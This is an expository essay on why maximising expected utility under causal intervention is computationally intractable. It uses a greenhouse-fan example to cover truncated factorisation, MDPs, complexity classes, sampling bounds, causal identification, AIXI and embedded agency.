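# Why maximising expected utility under intervention is intractable, and how agents break it into parts

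## The ideal decision rule and what it asks an agent to compute

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is uncertain what its actions will lead to. An agent is anything that chooses between actions, such as a person, a firm or a robot. Under the standard theory, the agent should maximise expected utility. It gives every possible outcome a score, called its utility. For each action, it multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability of that outcome and adds up the results. It then takes the action with the highest total. The causal form of the theory requires the probabilities to describe what would happen if the agent intervened and performed the action, which can differ sharply from what usually goes along with the action.

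The ideal decision rule can be written in one line, but nobody can carry it out except on small or specially structured problems. In *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality*, Ortega, Braun and colleagues (2015) trace the recognition of this to Herbert Simon's work in 1956, soon after the theory took its modern form. They remark that exact methods still cannot solve problems of moderate complexity, despite vast computing power. Practical agents replace the rule with something that requires less computation, very often by splitting one large decision into smaller ones. Judging those replacements requires an exact statement of the original rule.

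### Utility and probability

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* begins with a student who wrongly concludes that he should not study. He reasons that studying is wasted effort whether he is going to pass or fail, but he ignores that studying changes the probability of passing. The expected utility of studying is the probability of passing if he studies times the utility of having studied and passed, plus the probability of failing if he studies times the utility of having studied and failed. The expected utility of not studying is calculated the same way, using the probabilities and utilities that apply if he does not study.

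On the standard view, utility only encodes what the agent prefers, so it need not be money or pleasure. Representation theorems justify representing these preferences with numbers. If preferences among acts meet constraints such as transitivity (whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C), some probability function and utility function give expected utilities that rank the acts as the agent does. Halpern and Piermont (2024) prove a version for interventions, recovering a causal model, a probability over the external factors and a utility on outcomes from preferences that satisfy their axioms. Because these theorems concern the pattern of an agent's preferences, an agent could satisfy the axioms without ever calculating an expected utility. The theorems also give no method for completing preferences that are only half formed.

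*A Causal Markov Condition for Value* (2026) disputes the view that utility is only preference, and argues that causal beliefs should constrain it too. For example, someone who learns that a pill has no causal effect should stop valuing it differently depending on whether they have a headache. The paper divides a utility function into local terms along the causal graph, so that an agent can see which terms to revise and which to keep when its causal assumptions change.

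### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a directed graph of variables with a rule for how each variable depends on its direct causes, the variables whose arrows point into it (its "parents"). The arrows never form a loop. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, use a detailed version, the structural causal model, in which every variable is a function of its parents and of unobserved background factors, and all the randomness sits in the background factors. If no hidden factor affects two variables at once, the model reduces to one conditional probability per variable, P(vᵢ | paᵢ), where paᵢ stands for the values of the parents. Multiplying them gives the probability of any complete state of affairs:

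P(v₁, …, vₙ) = P(v₁ | pa₁) × … × P(vₙ | paₙ)

An intervention, written do(a), sets a variable A to the value a from outside, so that its usual causes no longer determine it. The effect on the formula is small. The factor for A drops out and the others stay:

P(v₁, …, vₙ | do(a)) = the product of P(vᵢ | paᵢ) over every variable except A, if A has the value a; otherwise 0

This is the truncated factorisation, also called the g-formula or the manipulated density (*Causal Structure Learning*, 2017). The factor for A can be dropped because, once somebody has fixed A at a, that value has probability 1 and every other value has probability 0, whatever values A's parents take (*Polynomial Constraints in Causal Bayesian Networks*, 2012). The formula also assumes that the remaining factors don't change. This assumption, called modularity, can be false. For example, it would fail in a greenhouse where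 the gardener changed how he watered the plants when he saw someone switch the fan by hand.

The ideal rule is then:

choose the action a with the highest EU(a) = Σₓ P(x | do(a)) U(x)

where the sum runs over all outcomes x. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, states the rule in this form and lists the absurdities that follow from using the ordinary conditional probability P(x | a) instead. Patients would avoid the doctor to make it less probable that they are seriously ill, and people would tamper with barometers to prevent storms. An agent that has already made an observation o conditions on it as usual and then intervenes, which gives P(x | o, do(a)); MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, take this as the formula of causal decision theory. Some decision theories define the expectation differently: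 evidential decision theory treats the action as a piece of news and conditions on it, and functional decision theory, the proposal of Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) in *Functional Decision Theory*, treats the decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output of that function would be best.

### A greenhouse fan

Suppose a greenhouse has a fan on an unreliable thermostat. Half of all days are hot. The fan runs on 90% of hot days and 10% of cool days. The probability that the plants wilt depends on both the weather and the fan:

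| | Fan on | Fan off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hot day | 0.4 | 0.8 |
| Cool day | 0.1 | 0.2 |

The owner logs whether the fan was on and whether the plants wilted, but not the weather. Nine out of ten days with the fan on were hot, so the plants wilted on a fraction 0.9 × 0.4 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.37 of those days. One out of ten days with the fan off was hot, so the plants wilted on a fraction 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26 of those days. Going by the log, the owner should unplug the fan.

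We can calculate what happens if the owner takes over the switch by dropping the factor for the fan. The weather keeps its even odds however the owner sets the switch. With the fan on, the plants wilt with probability 0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.25, and with it off, 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.50. So the fan halves the risk, and the advice based on the log was backwards. The fan looked harmful only because it tended to run on days when the plants were more likely to wilt anyway.

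Bareinboim and colleagues give a medical example in which the records are harder to correct than the greenhouse log. Patients' ages are spread evenly on a scale from 0 to 1. Doctors give treatment 0 to patients at 0.8 or above and treatment 1 to the rest. Patients recover under treatment 0 if their age is below 0.4, and under treatment 1 if it is below 0.4 − Δ, where Δ is positive. If Δ = 0.2, then in the records nobody recovers under treatment 0 and 25% recover under treatment 1, yet giving everyone treatment 0 would cure 40% and giving everyone treatment 1 only 20%. If the greenhouse owner had also noted the weather, they could have worked out the right figures from the log, because it covers some hot days without the fan and some cool days with it. Adding ages to the clinic's records would not help, because no young patients received treatment 0. Someone would have to try it on them or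 bring in knowledge from elsewhere.

### Four jobs inside the rule

The agent has to obtain a model, sum over outcomes, search over actions, and plan for what it will observe later. Each can take a lot of computation even when the others take little.

**Obtaining a model.** The fan model needs seven numbers: one for the weather, two for the fan and four for the wilting. *A Primer on Causal Analysis* (2018) calculates how many more an agent would need without the causal assumptions, using a network of three yes-or-no variables that also needs seven. The agent would need thirty further numbers to describe the results of the six possible interventions on a single variable and the twelve on a pair.

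But the agent has to know the graph. Three variables allow 25 graphs without loops, five allow 29,281, and ten allow about 4 × 10¹⁸. *Incorporating structural uncertainty in causal decision making* (2025) calls averaging over all of them prohibitive for even moderately sized systems. It suggests keeping only a short list of probable graphs, at the risk of leaving out the true one, or concentrating on the possible parents of the action and the outcome. Hidden common causes add a difficulty that more computing power cannot solve. *Verifying formulas for interventional distributions* (2026) explains that the truncated factorisation then includes hidden variables as well as observed ones, and data on the observed ones may not determine the answer.

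In the fan example, the expected utility of each action is a sum of four terms, one for each combination of hot or cool and wilted or not. Every further yes-or-no variable doubles the number of terms, so thirty variables give more than a billion. The truncated factorisation makes each term easy to compute but doesn't reduce the number of terms, and no known method avoids this exponential growth in all cases.

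**Searching over actions.** Ortega and colleagues describe the obvious procedure of evaluating every candidate action in turn and keeping the best so far. This is easy with two fan settings. But when an action consists of many separate settings, the candidates include every combination of them, and finding the best can be hard even when evaluating any one is easy.

**Planning for later observations.** If a wilted crop in the fan example costs 100 and a day's electricity for the fan costs 20, an owner who must set the switch without knowing the weather expects −25 − 20 = −45 with the fan on and −50 with it off, and so leaves it on every day. If the owner can read a thermometer first, running the fan is better on a hot day (−60 against −80) but worse on a cool day (−30 against −20). Running it only on hot days averages −40, so the thermometer is worth 5 a day. The owner can find this value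 only by working out in advance what to do after each reading.

The two calculations use the same numbers in a different order. Without the thermometer, the owner averages over the weather for each setting and then picks the better setting, whereas with it, the owner picks the better setting for each kind of weather and then averages. Liu and Ihler (2012), in *Belief Propagation for Structured Decision Making*, write every sequence of decisions by an agent with perfect memory as alternating sums and maximums: sum over what the agent sees first, maximise over its first decision, sum over what it sees next, and so on. The calculation starts from the end of this sequence. Because swapping a sum with a maximum can change the answer, the agent can't simply choose the order that needs the least computation.

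Some actions are worth taking mainly for what they reveal. *Unintended Consequences* (2026) defines an action as an intervention paired with a set of variables to observe. The action's value is its immediate utility plus the discounted value of choosing later with better information.

### Policies, MDPs and POMDPs

A policy is a rule that assigns an action to each possible history of observations, such as "fan on when it is hot, off when it is cool". A policy may also randomise, but Liu and Ihler show that the best deterministic policy always does as well as the best randomised one, so a single agent maximising expected utility can ignore randomised policies.

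Most work on sequential decisions uses the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability P(s′ | s, do(a)) of each next state s′ after taking action a in state s, and a reward R(s, a). It often includes a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, which multiplies a reward t steps away by γᵗ. The agent's task is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of discounted rewards. This is still the ideal rule, with policies as the options, whole sequences of states and actions as the outcomes, and the discounted sum of rewards as the utility.

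The process is "Markov" because the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (1999), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, point out that this is a property of the model, not of the system itself. If the next state also depends on the previous few days, the modeller can include those days in the state, which makes the model Markov again but enlarges the set of states.

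The transition probabilities in an MDP have to be interventional, and an agent that estimates them by watching someone else act can get them badly wrong. In a stock-keeping model from Bareinboim and colleagues, an unrecorded operating error affects both the manager's orders and the next day's stock. In the manager's records, an empty store that orders nothing is full the next day with probability 0.1, but if the agent itself decides to order nothing, the probability is 0.82. The manager's decisions earn a discounted profit of 1, while a simple policy based on the day's stock earns 8.2.

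In a partially observable MDP (POMDP), the agent gets only imperfect observations of the state. Boutilier and colleagues give the example of an office robot that fetches coffee and mail and tidies a laboratory. The robot cannot tell whether there is mail unless it is in the mail room, and even there its sensors sometimes fail to detect it. The robot must therefore act on its history of observations, or on a summary of that history called a belief, which assigns a probability to every state. An instruction such as "if it is hot, run the fan" is complete in an MDP, but in a POMDP it has to cover every degree of confidence that it is hot.

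The robot example also shows how quickly states multiply. There are five locations, five levels of tidiness and four yes-or-no features (whether there is mail, whether the robot is carrying it, and two similar features for coffee), which makes 5 × 5 × 2⁴ = 400 states. One more yes-or-no feature would double that to 800.

### Ten greenhouses

The owner now has several greenhouses. Each is in one of 4 states (hot or cool, with a healthy or a wilted crop), and each day the owner takes one of 3 actions in it (run the fan, water the plants, or do nothing). A single greenhouse therefore has 12 combinations of state and action, and 12 × 4 = 48 transition probabilities. If the owner can see the state and chooses actions based only on it, there are 3⁴ = 81 possible policies, few enough to try them all.

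With ten such greenhouses there are 4¹⁰ = 1,048,576 joint states and 3¹⁰ = 59,049 joint actions, which make about 62 billion state-action pairs. The full transition table lists a probability for every possible next joint state for each pair, so it has about 6.5 × 10¹⁶ entries. If the owner cannot see the states directly, their belief is a list of over a million probabilities that changes with every reading.

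These counts hold whether or not the greenhouses are connected. Ten sealed buildings in different towns require a table of the same size as ten bays that share a water tank and a power line. An agent that applies the ideal rule literally to joint states therefore does the same amount of work in both cases.

### How computer scientists grade difficulty

A big computer could hold a table with 62 billion rows, but twenty greenhouses would give about 4 × 10²¹ rows, which no computer could hold. Complexity theory studies how the time or memory a method needs grows with n, the length of the problem's description. A problem counts as tractable if some method solves it in time that grows as a polynomial in n, such as n² or n³, but not if every method needs time that grows like 2ⁿ.

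Whether an algorithm counts as efficient depends on how the
size of the problem is measured. Ortega and colleagues say that efficient algorithms exist for solving an MDP that the agent knows, but not for solving a POMDP exactly. "Efficient" here means polynomial in the number of states. The owner can describe ten separate greenhouses on a page or two, but the number of joint states grows exponentially with the number of greenhouses, so an algorithm that takes polynomial time in the number of states can take exponential time in the length of the description.

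The main classes are easiest to see with the fans all drawing on one battery:

| Class | What belongs to it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| P | Yes-or-no questions that some method answers in polynomial time | Does this particular set of fans stay within the battery's charge? |
| NP | Yes-or-no questions where every "yes" has a short proof that one can check in polynomial time | Is there a set of fans that stays within the charge and saves crops worth at least 1,000? |
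| #P | Questions about how many such proofs there are | How many sets of fans stay within the charge? |
| PSPACE | Yes-or-no questions that need only polynomial memory, however long the work takes | Over n days of reading thermometers and setting fans, does some policy keep the expected loss under a limit? |
| EXP | Yes-or-no questions that some method answers within time 2 to the power of a polynomial in n | The same with no last day, when the owner sees every state but describes the greenhouses one by one |
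| Undecidable | Yes-or-no questions that no method answers correctly in every case, given any amount of time | Will this control program ever stop running? |

P is contained in NP, NP in PSPACE, and PSPACE in EXP. Counting is at least as hard as NP, since a count of the proofs shows whether any exist, and it can be done in polynomial memory by checking candidate proofs one by one. P and EXP have been proved different, so at least one class in this chain is strictly larger than the one before it, but nobody has proved which. Most researchers believe that P and NP differ, and claims that a problem is "intractable" often depend on that belief.

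Researchers show that a problem is hard by reduction, which means translating a problem already known to be hard into the new one. In the knapsack problem, items have weights and values, a bag has a weight limit, and the task is to decide whether some selection of items fits in the bag and is worth at least a given amount. To translate this into the greenhouse problem, each item becomes a greenhouse whose fan draws as much power as the item weighs and whose crop is worth as much as the item, and the battery holds as much as the bag. A fast method for the greenhouse problem would therefore solve every knapsack problem quickly. It would also solve every problem in NP quickly, because each of those can be translated into a knapsack problem. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would give a fast method for all of NP, and NP-complete if it also belongs to NP. PSPACE-hard and EXP-hard have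 the corresponding meanings. A proof of EXP-hardness is the strongest of these, because it rules out a polynomial method without relying on any unproved assumption about P and NP.

All of these are worst-case results. NP-hardness means that, if P and NP differ, no method is fast on every instance, but the instances an agent actually meets may still be easy. For example, the owner's puzzle is trivial if the battery can power all the fans at once. *Idealized agents are approximate causal mirrors*, a post on the Alignment Forum, says that its ideal agent, taken literally, would have to be as big as the universe. A commenter there argues that we should worry little about worst cases because average difficulty is what matters, and that an agent that can watch the results and keep correcting its course can manage with quite coarse approximations. That seems right for many environments, but somebody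 has to show which ones. The commenter names some exceptions, including well-designed codes and chaotic systems over long periods.

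## Computing the expected utility of one action

An agent with only one action to evaluate has no alternatives to search and no later choices to plan, but it still has to average the utility of everything that might happen after do(a). If it has a complete causal model and has observed nothing yet, simulation quickly gives a good estimate. The work grows when the agent has to take observations into account or when parts of the model are missing. An agent that allows for every world a computer could simulate can't finish the calculation.

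### A known model and nothing observed

Once do(a) has removed the factor for the action, the rest of the formula is an ordinary product of conditional probabilities. This product, together with its graph, is a Bayesian network, and computing probabilities from it is called inference. Evaluating an action therefore takes as much computation as inference in the remaining network.

Exact inference is #P-hard. In *The Parameterized Complexity of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Networks*, Kwisthout shows how to turn any logical formula into a network. Each of the formula's n yes-or-no variables becomes a fair coin. Each "and", "or" and "not" becomes a variable whose value its parents fully determine, and the last of these is true exactly when the whole formula is true. All 2ⁿ outcomes of the coin flips are equally likely, so the last variable is true with probability (number of outcomes that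 satisfy the formula) / 2ⁿ. Kwisthout's example is "neither x₁ nor x₂, and not x₃", which one outcome in eight satisfies.

If the agent gets utility 1 when the formula is true and 0 when it is false, its expected utility is that same fraction, and multiplying by 2ⁿ gives the number of satisfying results. So a fast exact method for computing expected utility would also be a fast method for counting solutions, which is the standard #P-hard problem. Chakraborty, Meel and Vardi (2019), in *On the Hardness of Probabilistic Inference Relaxations*, recall Toda's theorem that a single call to a counting routine is enough to solve any problem in the polynomial hierarchy. This hierarchy is a series of complexity classes that starts with P and NP and is widely believed to extend far beyond them.

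An agent that can tolerate a small error can estimate the expected utility by forward sampling. It sets A to a and goes through the other variables in an order that puts parents before children, drawing a random value for each from its distribution given its parents' values. It records the utility of the result, repeats the run many times and averages the utilities. Each run takes one draw per variable, so a model with a thousand variables needs about a thousand steps per run, while the exact sum has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ terms.

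Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of runs. Put utility on a scale from 0 to 1, and let s be the average over n independent runs. Then

P(|s − EU(a)| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

For an error of at most 0.01 with 95% confidence, the right-hand side must be no more than 0.05 when ε = 0.01. Solving for n gives n ≥ ln(40) / (2 × 0.01²) ≈ 18,444.4, so 18,445 runs are enough. *8.6 Stochastic Simulation*, from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents*, gives the same figure for estimating a probability, and the inequality holds for any average of independent quantities between 0 and 1. The number of runs it requires doesn't depend on the number of variables. For an error of 0.1, raising the confidence from 95% to 99% increases the number of runs only from 185 to 265, but each further decimal place of precision multiplies the number by a hundred.

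This doesn't contradict the hardness result, because recovering the exact count takes far more precision. With thirty coins, the agent would need an error below 2⁻³¹, and guaranteeing that with Hoeffding's inequality would take about 8.5 × 10¹⁸ runs. Adding up the roughly one billion terms directly would be nearly eight billion times less work.

### Rare outcomes with very large utilities

The figure of 18,445 assumes that utilities lie between 0 and 1. If they spread over a range R, the agent needs R² times as many runs to get the same error in the original units.

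For example, suppose that running the greenhouse fan for a day carries a one-in-a-million risk of an electrical fire that would cost 100 million. This risk adds 100 to the expected daily loss. Apart from fire, running the fan costs 45 a day on average and leaving it off costs 50, so the fire risk makes leaving it off the better choice. But a simulation of 18,445 days has only about a 1.8% chance of including even one fire. Nearly always, it will include none, and running the fan will look better. If it includes one fire, the estimated daily loss from fire jumps to about 5,400. No simulation of this size can give an estimate near 100, and getting within 10 of it with 95% confidence would take about 400 million simulated days.

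The owner can do much better with importance sampling, which here means simulating fires on purpose. The simulated fan starts a fire on half of all days, and the owner corrects for this by multiplying the cost of each fire by 2 in a million, the ratio of the true probability to the simulated one. Each fire then counts as 200, and 738 runs are enough to estimate the fire's share of the loss to within 10. This works because the owner already knows what the disaster is and where it enters the model. If the disaster requires some unknown combination of faults, the agent first has to find one that causes it, which can be as hard as finding an assignment that satisfies a formula.

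For this reason, an error measured as a percentage of the true value is much harder to guarantee than a fixed error. Kwisthout points out that a method with any such guarantee would have to distinguish a probability of zero from a tiny positive one. Applied to the network built from a formula, it would determine whether the formula has a solution, which is an NP-complete problem.

Chakraborty and colleagues ask what changes if the agent has a SAT solver, a program that decides whether a formula has a solution. These programs have improved greatly over three decades, though no known solver is fast on every formula. If each call to the solver counts as a single step, estimating a count to within a given percentage, with high probability, becomes efficient. Several other common approximations don't, including those that must guarantee their error without relying on chance. The paper also shows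 that deciding whether a count lies above or below a threshold becomes efficient if either answer is acceptable inside a gap around the threshold. This suits an agent comparing two actions, because it doesn't need to get near-ties right.

### After an observation

An agent that has already observed something needs P(x | o, do(a)) in place of P(x | do(a)). The obvious way to adapt forward sampling is rejection sampling, which discards every run whose simulated observation differs from the real one and averages over the rest. *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* gives an example in which somebody sees smoke in a building but hears no report of people leaving. That combination has probability 0.0128, so rejection sampling keeps only about 13 runs in 1,000. Collecting the 185 kept runs needed for an error of 0.1 takes about 14,500 runs in total.

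In general, the number of runs needed grows as 1 / P(o). Suppose the owner has thirty greenhouses, each equally likely to be hot or cool independently of the others, and reads all thirty thermometers. Every possible set of readings has probability 2⁻³⁰, or about one in a billion. Collecting 18,445 matching runs would therefore take about 2 × 10¹³ runs, or about 230 days at a million runs a second. The textbook makes the same point about complicated models in general, and adds that people often want a diagnosis because something unusual has happened.

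If the thirty greenhouses are sealed off from each other, the owner can simulate them one at a time and keep half of the runs for each. If they are connected, the owner can fix the observed variables at their observed values and weight each run by how probable those values were in that run. Weighting often helps, but no method helps in every case.

Cooper (1990) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks* that exact inference is NP-hard. Three years later, Dagum and Luby proved in *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks is NP-Hard* that estimating a probability after an observation is also NP-hard, for any guaranteed error below 1/2. According to Kwisthout, their proof holds even with only one observed variable and at most three parents per variable.

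Given the network for a formula, an agent could use even such crude estimates to find a solution. Suppose it observes that the formula is true and estimates the probability that x₁ is true. If x₁ is false in every solution, the correct probability is 0, so an estimate with an error below 1/2 must be below 1/2. If x₁ is true in every solution, the estimate must be above 1/2. The agent can therefore set x₁ to whichever value the estimate makes more likely, and if the formula has a solution, at least one will remain. It substitutes that value into the formula and repeats the process for x₂ and the other variables. After n estimates it has a complete assignment, which it can check quickly. If the assignment fails, the formula had no solution. A fast method for making these estimates would therefore solve every problem in NP quickly.

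An agent that estimates every probability as 0.5 is never wrong by more than 0.5. If P and NP differ, no fast deterministic method can guarantee an error below 0.5 in every network. Huggins (2013) explains in *Complexity of Inference in Bayesian Networks* that the same limit applies to randomised methods, under assumptions that most complexity theorists accept.

Roth (1993), in *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (journal version 1996), proves that counting solutions is intractable even for simple formulas, such as those that use no "not", have only short clauses and repeat each variable only a few times. Finding one solution to such a formula is trivial, because making every variable true satisfies it. Counting is also hard for Horn formulas, which consist of rules of the form "if this and this, then that", although a fast method can tell whether a Horn formula has a solution. For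 most of these restricted families, even approximating the count is hard. An agent may therefore see quickly how an outcome could come about and still be unable to say how probable it is.

Excluding near-certainties does help. The networks built from formulas contain variables whose probability jumps between 0 and 1 depending on their parents. Dagum and Luby returned to the problem in 1997 with a measure of how much such probabilities can vary. For each value of each variable, they divide its highest conditional probability by its lowest, then take the largest ratio in the network. In the fan example, the fan runs with probability 0.9 on hot days and 0.1 on cool days, which gives the largest ratio, 9. In a formula's network, the measure is infinite. Huggins concludes that determinism makes the problem hard, but Kwisthout's survey shows that it is only one of the causes. Dagum and Luby's method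 also requires the number of observed variables to stay small, so it can still fail with thirty thermometers.

Exact methods such as variable elimination, which sums out one variable at a time, are also fast when the graph's connections are sparse enough. Otherwise, agents often use methods with no guarantee. *9.4 Probabilistic Inference*, from the 2023 edition of the same textbook, describes one family of these, variational inference. It picks a class of networks that are easy to calculate with, such as those with no arrows, and finds the member closest to the real problem. Chakraborty and colleagues accept that methods without guarantees often work well in practice, but consider them inappropriate for diagnosing a life-threatening disease when the treatment is also dangerous.

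### A model with gaps

So far the agent has known every number in its model. If it knows only the graph, including where hidden common causes may act, it has to get the numbers from records. An effect is identified if all models that have this graph and produce the same records also imply the same result for do(a). If an effect isn't identified, collecting more records of the same kind will not determine it.

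For example, the greenhouse log without the weather fits at least two models equally well. In the true model, hot weather makes a helpful fan look harmful. In another, the weather has no effect on the plants and the fan harms them, so the risks stay at the logged 37% with the fan on and 26% with it off, whoever works the switch. If the graph allows both models, the owner can't tell from the log which is true.

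Recording the weather would solve the problem, but so can a quite different measurement. Suppose the fan affects the plants only by moving the air, and a meter records whether the air is moving. It moves on 80% of days with the fan on and 20% of days with it off, whatever the weather. The earlier wilting risks now depend on the air instead of directly on the fan: on hot days 0.4 with moving air and 0.8 with still air, on cool days 0.1 and 0.2. The log then shows these rates of wilting:

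| | Fan on | Fan off |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Air moving | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| Air still | 0.74 | 0.26 |

The raw totals, about 44% with the fan on and 23% with it off, are again misleading. But within a row, the fan's setting matters only because it is a clue to the weather. The fan was on for half of all days, so the owner averages each row with equal weights, which gives 0.25 for moving air and 0.50 for still air. Turning the fan on then gives a risk of 0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.50 = 0.30, and turning it off gives 0.2 × 0.25 + 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.45. This calculation, Pearl's front-door formula, gives the correct values without the owner having to observe the weather.

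*Identification of Joint Interventional Distributions in Recursive Semi-Markovian Causal Models* (Shpitser and Pearl, 2006) gives an algorithm that determines whether such a formula exists for a given graph and effect. The algorithm returns either a formula that uses only observed probabilities or a hedge, which is a structure in the graph that proves two models can produce the same observed probabilities but different effects. The algorithm runs in polynomial time in the size of the graph, but evaluating the formula may take much longer because it may contain sums as large as those in ordinary inference. The result also assumes that every combination of values has some chance of appearing in the records, which is false for the clinic in which no young patients received treatment 0.

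An agent that can't identify an effect from records can estimate it by trying the action. Hoeffding's inequality applies to real days as well as simulated ones, provided they are independent. Estimating the effect of one fan setting to within 0.01 would take 18,445 days, or about 50 years. But the true risks, 25% and 50%, are far enough apart that the agent can tell which is lower by estimating each to within 0.1. That takes 185 days per setting, or about a year for both.

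An agent that doesn't know the graph may not even know which way an arrow points. The same fan log fits a third story, in which an assistant switches the fan on when he sees the plants drooping. In that story wilting causes the fan to run, so if the agent takes over the switch, the plants wilt on 31.5% of days whether the fan is on or off. With only two variables, the agent can't distinguish an arrow from its reverse, however many days it logs, unless it assumes something more about how causes work.

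A common way to learn a graph is to score each candidate on how well it fits the data, with a penalty for complexity, and look for the highest score. Chickering (1996), in *Learning Bayesian Networks is NP-Complete*, proved that deciding whether any graph reaches a given score is NP-complete when each variable may have up to k parents, for every k from 2 upwards. The proof uses a standard Bayesian score. When each variable can have only one parent, fast methods find the best graph. Chickering, Heckerman and Meek (2004), in *Large-Sample Learning of Bayesian Networks is NP-Hard*, proved that the search stays hard even in the limit of unlimited data, if variables may have three or more parents. Practical programs search for a good graph without a guarantee of finding the best, and an agent that uses such a program should treat its expected utilities as depending on the graph found.

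### Every computable world

An agent could also refuse to assume a graph or even a list of variables. Marcus Hutter's AIXI is the best-known definition of such an agent. It interacts with its environment in steps, sending out an action a and receiving an observation o and a reward r. It considers every computer program that could be producing what it receives. Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, write its choice at step k as

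aₖ := arg max over aₖ of Σ(oₖrₖ) … max over aₘ of Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q : U(q, a₁…aₘ) = o₁r₁…oₘrₘ) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The last sum is the agent's model of the world. U is a universal computer, which can run any program. The sum covers every program q that would output exactly this sequence of observations and rewards if the agent took these actions. A program of ℓ(q) bits has weight 2^(−ℓ(q)), so a program ten bits shorter than another counts 1,024 times as much. The square brackets contain the total reward up to the last step, m. The alternating sums and maximums are the same as in any decision with later observations.

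No program can carry out this calculation. To compute the last sum, the agent has to know which programs ever produce the required output, and some programs run forever without producing it. No general method can tell these from programs that are merely slow. The agent can find more of the sum by running all programs for longer, but it never knows how much is still missing. *On the Computability of AIXI* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that no program can compute AIXI's choices even in the limit, through a series of guesses that eventually settles on the right action. It also proves that a program can do this for a version of AIXI that accepts any action within a fixed margin of the best, though the program can't determine when its guesses have settled.

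Hutter's own computable version, AIXItl, considers only programs of at most l bits that take at most t steps to choose an action. Each program must also estimate the value of its own behaviour, and AIXItl admits only programs for which it finds a proof that this estimate is never too high. Each time it must act, it runs the admitted programs and takes the action chosen by the one with the highest estimate. Choosing each action takes time of order t × 2ˡ. A limit of 100 bits, about twelve characters of text, already allows some 10³⁰ programs.

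In *A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation*, Veness, Ng and colleagues (2011) built a version of AIXI that could run in practice. They replaced the set of all programs with context trees, which predict the next bit from a limited number of recent bits. A shortcut let the agent average over an enormous number of these trees with little computation. The agent also sampled possible futures instead of working through all of them. Without being told the rules, it learned to play several small games well, including tic-tac-toe, a simplified form of poker and rock-paper-scissors against a predictable opponent. It improved at a partly hidden version of Pac-Man but stayed well short of the best play. Its success depended on the world being predictable from a short stretch of recent history, and it had no guarantee for computable worlds in general.

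Researchers have since tried several other approaches, though none makes the original sum computable. Catt and colleagues (2023), in *Self-Predictive Universal AI*, replaced much of the planning with an agent that predicts its own future actions, and proved that it approaches AIXI's performance under certain conditions. Grau-Moya and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Universal Predictors*, trained neural networks on the output of randomly generated programs so that they would learn to predict roughly as the sum over programs does. Yang-Zhao, Ng and Hutter (2024), in *Dynamic Knowledge Injection for AIXI Agents*, let people add new models while the agent runs.

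### An agent inside its world

Demski and Garrabrant argue that more computing power wouldn't make a real agent equivalent to AIXI. A real agent is part of its environment and therefore smaller than it, so the agent can't store an accurate, detailed model of the whole. AIXI doesn't have this problem because it is outside its environment and larger than it. Bayesian reasoning starts with a collection of possible worlds and rules some out, but a real agent can't hold even one complete description of the world it is in.

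A commenter on *Embedded World-Models*, an illustrated post that makes the same case, doubts that this always follows. The doubt seems reasonable, since a short program can generate a very large world. Demski and Garrabrant themselves allow that an agent might know the exact laws of physics and the initial state. But it would still have to work out what follows from them, and could do so only very approximately. It would then be uncertain about the consequences of its own beliefs, which ordinary probability theory doesn't permit. The agent also has to predict itself. If two agents try to predict each other by full simulation, neither simulation finishes.

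Leaving the true world out of an agent's hypotheses harms its predictions less than its actions. A Bayesian mixture of hypotheses loses only a bounded amount of predictive accuracy relative to the best one, even if all are false. But the agent's probabilities may be badly calibrated, its beliefs may oscillate forever, and it may get the causal structure wrong. Demski and Garrabrant note that the existing proofs that AIXI acts well all assume that the true world is among its hypotheses. This is a serious gap for the ideal rule, because evaluating do(a) depends on causal structure.

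Another commenter under *Embedded World-Models* goes further and argues that an agent usually can't carry out the rule "search all the strategies you could carry out and follow the best one". AIXItl, for example, searches all programs that take at most t steps, and needs about 2ˡ times as long as any of them. The commenter concludes that a good practical agent doesn't approximate the ideal one, any more than a strong chess player approximates the rule of consulting every possible chess player and weighting their advice by past results.

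A reply under the same post points out that searching a chess game to the end is also impossible, yet searching a few moves ahead and then scoring the position works quite well. The commenter answers that many series converge to π but only some give a good value after a few terms, so convergence can't explain the difference.

An average over 18,445 forward-sampled runs can fairly be called an approximation to expected utility because Hoeffding's inequality bounds its likely error. Nobody has a comparable bound for the distance between a program that fits on a real computer and a sum over all programs. One alternative is bounded optimality, which requires only the best program that the agent's own machine can run, although finding that program may also be beyond the machine.

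## Finding the best action or plan

An agent that could evaluate any action instantly would still have to find the best one, and the number of candidates can grow exponentially with the number of parts in an action or the number of observations a plan has to cover. Complexity theorists have proved that no method is fast in every case for several of the problems below, and most of them believe the same is true of the others.

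### A panel of switches

Suppose an action consists of setting n switches on a panel, and a machine starts only if the setting satisfies a logical formula. The agent gets utility 1 if the machine starts and 0 if it doesn't. Write x₁ for "switch 1 is on". With three switches, the formula might be

(x₁ or x₂) and (not x₁ or x₃) and (not x₂ or not x₃)

Nothing here is uncertain, and the agent can work out the utility of any setting by reading through the formula once. Two of the eight settings, on-off-on and off-on-off, start the machine. But a panel of a hundred switches has about 1.3 × 10³⁰ settings, and trying them all at a billion a second would take about 40 trillion years.

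Some formulas have shortcuts, but a method that quickly found the best action on every panel would also quickly decide whether any given formula has a solution. One would build the panel for that formula, find the best action and check whether its utility is 1. Deciding whether a formula has a solution is NP-complete, so finding the best action is NP-hard.

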